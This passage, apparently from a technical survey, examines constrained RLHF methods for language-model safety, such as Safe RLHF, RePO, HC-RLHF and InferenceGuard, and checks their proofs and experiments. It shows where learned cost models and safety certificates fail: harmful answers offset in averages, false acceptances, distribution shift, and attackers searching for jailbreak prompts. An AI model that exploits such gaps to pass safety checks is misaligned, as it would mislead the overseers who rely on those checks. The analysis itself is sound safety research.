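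These human judgements are better evidence than a fall in the cost model's own scores, which could have come from harmful responses that the model wrongly scored as safe. But labellers who apply the same guidelines in training and evaluation will miss the same kinds of harm in both. Some of the evaluation prompts also came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, so the 2.45% is little evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack. And because each round changed the prompts, the labels, both scoring models and several training settings, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the cost limit.

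To test the separate labels more directly, Dai and colleagues had labellers give a single overall preference between responses from the first round, then trained a model on these preferences with ordinary RLHF. Labellers agreed on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness. When the researchers checked samples, they approved less than 80% of the overall preferences, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. This model became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

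*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) repeated this comparison with a larger dataset and newer models. The two research groups overlap, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting model on helpfulness, then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | One overall label, ordinary RLHF | Separate labels, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 (from Llama 1) | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
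| Alpaca-2 (from Llama 2) | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Alpaca-3 (from Llama 3) | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

Models trained with separate labels did better in every case, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca-1 was only 0.4 points. As in the original experiment, the labels and the training method changed together, so the table doesn't show which of them helped. The quality of the data may matter more than either. When Ji and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on Alpaca-2 with separate labels from an older dataset, the trained model beat its starting model on harmlessness only 63.8% of the time, compared with 88.6% for ordinary RLHF on the new data.

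Human annotators graded the safety of responses on a scale where 3 or lower means unsafe. A cost of zero from the cost model corresponded to a grade between 3 and 4, so the learned boundary between safe and unsafe was, on average, in the right place.

### Why the KL penalty gives one best policy for each weight

Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare Safe RLHF with training on $r - \nu c$, where the weight $\nu$ was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The lowest two and highest three weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute Safe RLHF's advantage to its multiplier, which changes during training.

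In an ordinary CMDP this would be a natural explanation, because there may be no fixed weight that selects the right policy. The KL penalty removes that obstacle. For one prompt and a fixed $\lambda$, the policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \lambda c(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Define a new policy and the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

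$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r - \lambda c = \beta \ln(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into

$$\beta \ln Z_\lambda - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

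The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal policy.

As $\lambda$ rises, $\pi_\lambda$ changes smoothly and its average cost falls. If the reward-seeking policy at $\lambda = 0$ exceeds the cost limit and some policy has an average cost strictly below it, then at some $\lambda$ the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ equals the limit. That $\pi_\lambda$ solves the constrained problem, because any policy within the limit with a higher reward minus KL penalty would also have a higher penalised score at that $\lambda$, and $\pi_\lambda$ already has the highest.

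Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe response with reward 0 and cost −1 or a harmful one with reward 2 and cost +1. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the average cost be at most −0.9. If the harmful response has probability $p$, the average cost is $2p - 1$, so $p$ can be at most 5%. The odds of the harmful response under $\pi_\lambda$ are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(2 - \lambda) - (0 + \lambda)} = e^{2 - 2\lambda}$$

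Setting these odds to 1/19 gives $\lambda = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 \approx 2.47$. A designer who knew this number could fix $\lambda$ in advance and get the right policy. Without the KL penalty, the policy would always give the harmful response when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never give it when $\lambda$ is above 1.

With a weaker KL penalty, the policy is more sensitive to the weight. If $\beta = 0.1$, the right weight is about 1.15. With a weight of 1, half of the responses are harmful, and with a weight of 1.2, fewer than 2% are. The right weight also depends on the reference model. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gave the harmful response only 1% of the time, a weight of about 0.17 would be enough.

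With ideal training, then, Safe RLHF could not outperform the best fixed weight under the same cost limit and KL penalty. One explanation for its advantage is that the best weight lay between the ones tested. Another is that $r - \nu c$ is not divided by $1 + \nu$, so a larger fixed weight also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and lets the policy move further from the reference model. The experiment supports adjusting $\lambda$ as a way to find a good weight in one run, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight would do worse.

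### Computing λ before training

If a single number determines the best policy, it may be cheaper to find that number first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this with the dual function, which is the penalised score of the best policy for each $\lambda$. For a single cost limit it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d$$

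The best multiplier minimises $D$ over $\lambda \ge 0$. The slope of $D$ is the limit minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so $D$ stops falling when the policy just meets the limit. The curvature of $D$ is the variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. As long as the cost varies between responses to the same prompt, $D$ has only one minimum. In the example with two responses, the slope is zero when $\tanh(\lambda - 1) = 0.9$, which again gives $\lambda \approx 2.47$.

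The formula uses only responses from the reference model, so nobody has to train a new policy to evaluate it. The method works as follows:

1. The reference model writes many responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. A standard optimiser finds the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$.
3. The developer trains the language model once, with the fixed reward $r - \lambda c$.

In one illustration, Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the search for $\lambda$ converged quickly. A developer can reuse the same scores to try a different limit or $\beta$.

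They also state the limit differently, as a required improvement over the reference model's average safety score. Shifting every cost by an amount that depends only on the prompt then doesn't affect whether a model meets the limit. This is useful because comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine that amount. But the requirement is only relative, so if the reference model is harmful half the time, a model that improves on it greatly may still be unacceptable.

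Rare responses can make the computed $\lambda$ inaccurate. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose penalised score is 1 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight in the formula. If the reference model gives such a response once in 1,000 tries, it will be missing from 88% of samples of 128 responses, even though the trained policy might give it most of the time. The final training run is also imperfect, and $\lambda$ stays fixed even if the average cost ends up too high, so the developer has to measure the cost afterwards and, if necessary, train again.

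The same formula allows training in stages. The exponential splits into the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$, so a developer can train for reward first and then use the result as the reference model for training on cost alone. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that this procedure reaches the constrained optimum if the developer uses the best multiplier. In the example, the first stage raises the probability of the harmful response from 50% to 88%, and the second cuts it to 5%.

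### Does the last policy converge?

Robot experiments have shown that methods that keep adjusting $\lambda$ can oscillate. Theory for such methods typically covers the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer releases the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, February 2026) gives a convergence proof for the last policy of a modified method.

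They illustrate the problem with two responses, one with reward 1 and cost 0.7 and the other with reward 0 and cost −0.3. To keep the average cost at or below 0, a policy can give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already does so exactly 30% of the time, which makes it the best policy, and the best multiplier is 1. With $\beta = 0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary primal-dual training kept circling this solution, while the modified method converged to it.

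Smaller steps would also have helped. If the policy and $\lambda$ update simultaneously, ordinary training near the solution spirals towards it when the step size for $\lambda$ is below $\beta/(0.3 \times 0.7)$, or about 0.24. A weaker KL penalty lowers this threshold.

The modified method is called optimistic because it predicts the next policy and multiplier and uses the predictions in the actual updates. In the language-model version, the update to $\ln \lambda$ uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of $g_t$, the latest gradient for the multiplier. Summed over training, these terms equal the running total of the gradients plus the latest one, minus a constant. The method is therefore close to Stooke and colleagues' controller with equal weights on the running total and the current excess, but applied to $\ln \lambda$.

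Li and colleagues first prove their result for an idealised policy that can be any distribution over responses. They measure the distance from the solution as a KL divergence between policies plus the squared error in $\lambda$, and show that it is at most a constant times $\rho^t$ after $t$ rounds, with $\rho < 1$. They assume that scores are bounded, that at least one policy meets the limit with a margin, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$.

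A neural network can't produce every distribution, and it learns from noisy samples. For such policies, the theorem guarantees only that training ends up in a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. If each update has an error of $\varepsilon$, the size of the neighbourhood includes terms proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}^2}$$

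For whole responses, these terms are enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$. The second term would be small only if $\varepsilon$ were well below $10^{-900}$. The proof also treats the set of policies that the network can represent as convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. The stated assumptions make only the set of parameters convex, which does not guarantee that a neural network's set of policies is convex. The theorem therefore explains how the modified method prevents oscillation, but gives no useful bound for a real language model.

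Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on Alpaca-7B, using the scoring models released by Dai and colleagues. It met the safety limit and earned more reward than ordinary primal-dual training, which ended with worse safety scores. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their step size for $\lambda$ was at least twelve times as large. The result shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings better, but not that it beats well-tuned ordinary training. The same models that guided the training also produced the scores.

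Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a weaker kind of convergence for neural-network policies. Their method approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer help, but this may not be the best policy. The proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the quantity that plays the role of $\lambda$. An ordinary Lagrangian doesn't meet this condition because it is linear in $\lambda$. They also trained a 70-million-parameter language model on Safe RLHF data. Its combined objective levelled off, but that alone doesn't show whether the model met a cost limit.

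### How laboratories have combined the two scores

Some of the best-known published methods from AI companies combine safety and helpfulness response by response, without a limit on average cost. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta described an early example in *Llama 2* (2023). They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with a score between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

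The rule is closer to a switch between two scores than to the hand-adjusted weights Dai and colleagues describe. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the reward becomes 0.9, and further safety improvements don't increase it. Meta reported that the threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses on its test set, so on untagged prompts the helpfulness score could determine the reward for many of the rest.

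Researchers at OpenAI have published two other rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a weighted sum of graded features, such as whether a refusal is judgemental, to the ordinary reward. They fit the weights so that better responses rank above worse ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response can count as helpful if it offers a safe alternative to the request.

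The question about becoming a serial killer shows how the rules differ. The table uses invented scores for the refusal, the full instructions and the discussion of what criminologists know.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2, tagged prompt | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Instructions | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
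| Criminology | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

On a tagged prompt, Llama 2's rule favours the refusal because it ignores helpfulness. The product favours the discussion of criminology, which most people would call the best response, without needing a tag. Multiplying the scores also limits the damage from some false acceptances. If the safety model wrongly gave the instructions a score of 0.6, their product would rise to 0.54, still below the criminology response. On an untagged prompt, the instructions would score 0.9 under Llama 2's rule and rank first.

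Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores still allows trade-offs between them. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets the same reward as one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Unlike a cost limit, none of these rules lets the developer choose the average level of harm in advance. But they avoid one weakness of a cost limit, under which very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average.

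### Do violations during training matter?

During training, a chatbot's outputs usually go only to a scoring model, so the developer can let the policy exceed the cost limit for thousands of updates, then test the saved versions and release one that passes.

Violations still do some harm in this setting. In Safe RLHF, labellers had to read the responses, and about half of those from the starting model were harmful. If training stops at a fixed time, oscillation can also leave the final policy at a bad point in the cycle. Each round of Safe RLHF starts from the model the previous round produced, so a poor result in one round affects the next round's data and reference model.

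The choice of method affects how harmful the intermediate policies become. In the example with a 5% target, training that starts with $\lambda = 0$ initially optimizes reward alone, which moves the harmful share from 50% towards 88% until $\lambda$ has grown. Training with the precomputed multiplier of 2.47 lowers the share from the first update, but the share stays above the target for most of the run.

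Those intermediate policies can do harm when an agent trains with real tools. If the agent attempts 10,000 tasks with a policy that has a 0.5% chance per task of sending a confidential file to the wrong person, it will make about 50 such mistakes. Raising $\lambda$ can make later mistakes less likely, but it can't undo the earlier disclosures. Preventing them requires applying the limit to every policy used in training, which Safe RLHF does not attempt.

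A developer can restore the chatbot's advantage by giving the agent simulated email, copies of files and no connection to outside systems. The simulation then has to reproduce the consequences that matter. If deleting a shared folder affects no one in the simulation, the harm may not be reflected in either the reward or the cost. Dai and colleagues also designed their method for single-turn conversations, so an agent would need a cost model that can judge a series of actions.

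When a language model must practise with real tools, the developer can either start from a policy already known to be safe and update it cautiously, for example with the log barrier method, or block dangerous actions before they run. Both approaches need a reliable judgement of harm before or during the action, but Safe RLHF's cost model scores only finished responses.

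## What a certified limit on a learned cost certifies

Safe RLHF replaces the goal of making every response safe with a limit on the average cost. Suppose a language model answers ten prompts, and the cost model scores nine answers at −1 and one at +8. The mean cost is −0.1, so the language model meets a limit of 0. Yet on Safe RLHF's scale, a score of +8 means a predicted 99.97% chance that a labeller would call the answer harmful.

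Later methods tighten this limit or prove that a trained model meets it. In all of them, the proof is about scores from a cost model.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If the limit were 0 and eight of ten answers scored −2, the other two could both score +8 and the model would still meet the limit. A model can therefore be too cautious on some prompts and harmful on others.

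Once the mean cost is below the limit, the multiplier λ shrinks, so training only weakly penalizes the remaining harmful answers. Peng and colleagues tested this with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses scored as unsafe. Further training under a limit on the mean did not make it safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $c$ with its positive part and maximises

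$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c, 0)\big]$$

In the example with ten prompts, the average penalty is now 0.8, and the model can't reduce it by changing the nine safe answers. Since penalties are never negative, requiring their average to be zero is the same as requiring every response to score 0 or less. Peng and colleagues prove that this strict problem is equivalent to finding the best policy against the worst possible λ. If a policy has any chance of a violation, raising λ makes its objective value arbitrarily low.

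The average penalty can't be negative, so no policy can fall below the limit, and Slater's condition fails. λ is therefore not an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. During training, it can only rise, until it reaches a cap that the developer sets. The algorithm trains on reward alone for responses that score as safe, and on a combination of reward and cost for the rest.

Because of the cap, the algorithm no longer solves the strict problem. The earlier example offered a choice between a safe response with reward 0 and a harmful one with reward 2 and cost 1. If the reference model gives both equally often and β = 1, the odds of the harmful response under RePO's penalty are $e^{2-\lambda}$. Reducing its probability to 5% takes a λ of about 4.9, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 15.8, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

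The table shows Peng and colleagues' main results.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Scored safe by the cost model | Judged safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
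| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs far below 0, yet the cost model scored 9% and 23% of their responses as unsafe. RePO reduced these shares to 4% and 9%, but the same cost model had also guided the training. GPT-4 judged 28% of the better RePO model's responses unsafe, compared with the cost model's 4%. This gap reflects different prompts as well as a different judge, because the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came largely from other datasets.

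### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares entire cost distributions. Its method, RAD, aims for a policy that is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. Equivalently, if $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of a model's responses stay at or below, the policy's $Q(q)$ should be no higher than the reference model's for every $q$.

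Optimising this condition directly is difficult, so RAD instead requires a total improvement of at least κ:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The integral includes improvements but leaves out any part of the distribution that gets worse. If the reference model scores 0 on all ten prompts and the new model scores −1 on nine and +8 on one, the total improvement is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the harmful answer scored +80. Any model that lowers the mean cost by κ satisfies this constraint, but so do some models that raise the mean, so the constraint is formally weaker than a limit on the mean. The theorem on RAD therefore guarantees only that the mean falls by κ minus the total deterioration. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they do not prove a limit on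 it.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest-cost responses, for example by counting only the worst few percent. This weighting seems to matter more than comparing distributions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with all the weight on the worst responses. That last version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful according to the reward model.

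GPT-4o-mini compared the harmlessness of the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. RAD with the best weighting beat Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts, lost on 21%, and tied on the rest. With equal weights, RAD won on 38% and lost on 40%.

### HC-RLHF: a test on fresh prompts

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025, returns to a limit on the mean and adds a statistical test. It works as follows:

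1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. In one experiment, these had 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.
2. The developer trains a candidate model by primal-dual training under a deliberately pessimistic limit, $\hat{\mu} + K\hat{s} \le d$, where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's recent costs.
3. The candidate answers the $m$ test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. Their mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $s$ give an upper confidence bound on the true mean:

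$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

4. If $U \le d$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large test set. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with 0 without subtracting $d$ from the scores, which is right only when $d = 0$.)

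The training limit has to be pessimistic because training checks the candidate against the same prompts many times, so the candidate may look safer on them than on new ones. With batches of 128 responses and a test set of 4,000, the formula for $K$ gives about 0.5, so training aims for a mean half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

The theorem states that

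$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a model with } \mathbb{E}[c] > d\big) \le \delta$$

The algorithm can make this mistake only if the candidate's true mean cost is above $d$ while the upper bound $U$ is at or below $d$. In that case $U$ lies below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds only if the test prompts had no influence on the candidate. If a developer trained ten models that were all just over the limit and gave each a fresh test with δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 65%. Returning "No Solution Found" also counts as a success under the theorem, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy it.

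The model in the ten-prompt example can pass this test. Over 4,000 prompts with the same mix of scores, the mean is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2.7 and $U$ is about −0.045. The theorem would certify this model even though 400 of its answers scored +8. The pessimistic limit used in training discourages such a model, because −0.1 + 0.5 × 2.7 is 1.25, well above 0, but the theorem does not depend on that limit.

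### What the HC-RLHF experiments establish

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0. None of the runs returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the experiment rules out only rates above about 9.5%, just below the 10% that the theorem allows.

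Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test catches bad candidates. The low failure rate may be entirely due to the pessimistic training limit. The runs also resampled prompts from one dataset, so they were not fully independent.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained one model with each method at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit is too few to establish a failure rate. Safe RLHF might also have met all five limits if its training target had been set slightly below each one.

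### What HC-RLHF assumes

The guarantee holds only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose the limit on mean cost is 0, and a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and +6 on attempts to make it misbehave. If 10% of test prompts are such attempts, the mean is −1.2 and the model passes. If their share rises above 25% after release, the mean exceeds the limit.

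The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is close to normally distributed. This is reasonable for thousands of moderate scores, but not for rare extreme ones. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores 1,000 and every other response scores −0.05. The true mean is about +0.05, but 67% of test sets of 4,000 prompts would contain no extreme response, and the model would pass on those sets. If the scores have known bounds, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. For 4,000 prompts with scores between −20 and 20, it requires a margin of about 0.68, compared with about 0.20 for the t-test if the standard deviation is 10.

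The most important assumption for true harm is that the cost model's score defines harm. In HC-RLHF, even the zero on this scale is arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's label terms. A model with an average cost of −3 meets a limit of 0, but it would fail if every score were 5 points higher, even though the comparisons would be unchanged. RAD's cost model has the same problem. The certificate therefore doesn't even bound how often labellers would call a response harmful.

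### Certifiable Safe-RLHF: a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give up on adjusting λ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit. In the earlier two-state example, any λ above 1 makes the right policy the only best one, which no fixed weight did, because going over the limit adds more penalty than reward and staying further below it doesn't reduce the penalty.

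Certifiable Safe-RLHF averages the costs before taking the positive part, whereas RePO takes the positive part of each cost first. Safe answers can therefore still offset harmful ones in Certifiable Safe-RLHF, even though its cost model scores each response between 0 and 1. On that scale, the ten-prompt example has nine scores of 0.27 and one of almost exactly 1. Their mean is 0.34, so the penalty is zero if the limit is 0.5.

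Their theorem states that if rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and $\lambda \ge R/\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The proof is by contradiction. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ would score less than $R - \lambda\varepsilon$, which is at most 0, while the best policy within the limit would score at least 0. But that holds only if that policy's average reward isn't negative. Otherwise, its score could be as low as $-R$, and the proof works only if $\lambda \ge 2R/\varepsilon$.

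Even with this correction, the bound is loose in practice. In one experiment, Pandit and colleagues set λ = 30. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, the corrected theorem guarantees only that the average cost is within 0.67 of the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. They choose λ by testing different values rather than by using $R$. At 30, every response scored as safe, but helpfulness dropped considerably. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that they use in training, and it describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

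### Is a classifier a better cost model?

Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons can override the safety labels in Safe RLHF's cost model. If labellers repeatedly rank a safe response as more harmful than an even safer one, its score may rise above 0. In their example, the safest response has a fixed score of −0.9, and comparisons outnumber labels by two to one. A response labelled safe then scores about +0.1.

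But Safe RLHF's loss includes a label term for each of the two responses in every comparison, so the comparisons do not outnumber the labels. With one label term per comparison, the same calculation gives the response a score of −0.45, which is still safe. The example also assumes that the safest response's score stays at −0.9, although both its label and the comparisons would push it lower.

Their other objection is that the cost model reacts to keywords. It gave unsafe scores to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical, and to an answer that advised someone to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They report about 92% agreement with human judgements. To measure this, they had both cost models score responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts then judged the responses that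 each model had passed as safe.

| Source of the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Judged unsafe by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The 92% is the share of passed responses that the experts also judged safe, so it does not cover the responses that the classifier rejected. The other 8% are false acceptances, which Safe RLHF's cost model made at nearly the same rate. The new classifier's advantage is that it passes many more safe responses.

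Even that advantage is uncertain, because Safe RLHF's cost model passed 9% of Safe RLHF's own responses here but 91% in Peng and colleagues' tests. The prompts differed, and the two groups may also have used different thresholds.

The false acceptances make the theorem a weaker assurance of safety in practice. Even if a policy satisfied the limit exactly and all its responses passed the classifier, human experts might still judge 6% to 9% of them unsafe.

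### Certificates for a model that stays unchanged

Developers can also apply a cost model at inference time, without retraining the language model. Pandit and colleagues generate several candidate responses to a prompt and choose the one with the highest $r - \lambda\max(0, c - d)$. They prove that if at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to each response, so safe answers to other users can't offset a harmful one, but it doesn't apply when every candidate is over the limit.

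Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit the total cost of each response. Their method, InferenceGuard, treats each token as an action with its own learned cost and keeps track of the remaining budget $z$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. The theorem states that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the mean, but it still applies only to a learned cost and an ideal policy.

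The implementation replaces infinity with a large number, generates several continuations at a time, and keeps the best ones. If it can't observe costs until a response is complete, a small network predicts whether each continuation will stay within the budget. This search may not find the ideal policy. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, so almost 9% violated a limit that is almost surely satisfied according to the theorem. With a model already trained using Safe RLHF, all responses stayed within the budget.

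The budget in these tests was a total of 10 over all tokens, which does not correspond to the zero point that Safe RLHF's cost model took from labellers' judgements. Ji and colleagues leave to future work whether the guarantee holds under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the precomputed multiplier at inference time. Their method, LARA, estimates λ from a small set of prompts and chooses responses by $r - \lambda c$. Their theorem bounds the difference between the estimated λ and the best one, with a stated confidence. It does not bound the harm of the chosen responses, or even their average learned cost.

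The bound is also impractically loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β = 1, reducing one of its error terms to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt. With β = 0.1, it takes about $10^{71}$.

Chittepu and colleagues describe the method as exact when it chooses among complete responses and as a heuristic when it chooses token by token. The best λ, however, is the one for the ideal policy under the KL penalty, and picking the highest-scoring of several samples gives a different distribution of responses. In their tests of choosing among complete responses, the estimated λ met the limit on average learned cost, while smaller values did not.

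GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same method barely changed, whether λ was 0, the estimated 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Alternatively, the learned cost may have fallen without much change in actual harm. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both judges are models.

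### Replacing the final scores with human labels

A developer could keep HC-RLHF's held-out test but have trusted people label each response as harmful or harmless. Training could still use a learned cost, since the test doesn't depend on how the developer produced the model. The certificate would then apply to harm as those people judge it.

The calculation also becomes simpler. If a model's true harm rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent responses are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, the developer needs

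$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A test of 299 responses with no harmful ones is enough. The formula is exact and doesn't assume a normal distribution. For small rates, the number of responses needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

| Harm rate to rule out | Harmless responses needed | Labelling time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
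| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 25 working years |

Even the smallest of these tests would catch the false acceptances that a learned certificate misses. If every response passed Pandit and colleagues' classifier but 6.2% were harmful, the chance of 299 harmless labels in a row would be about four in a billion. If all 4,000 labels in a test set the size of HC-RLHF's were harmless, a developer could rule out any harm rate above about 0.075%.

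To pass reliably, a model must have a harm rate far below the limit being tested. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-response test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The developer can decide in advance to tolerate one harmful response in a sample of 473, or two in 628, at the same confidence. Adding more responses only after a failed test would invalidate the calculation.

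Human labels can be wrong too. If labellers miss 20% of harmful responses at random, 299 harmless labels rule out only rates above about 1.25%. If they all miss the same kind of harm, a larger sample won't reveal it.

The rate of harmful responses can also be high on one topic even when the overall rate is low. To show that harm is under 1% in each of Safe RLHF's 14 categories, with 95% confidence in all 14 results together, a developer would need 561 harmless responses per category, or 7,854 in total. Even then, the result applies only if users' prompts resemble the sample. An attacker who searches for effective prompts may get harmful responses far more often than the certified rate.

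## How optimisation exploits errors in a learned safety model

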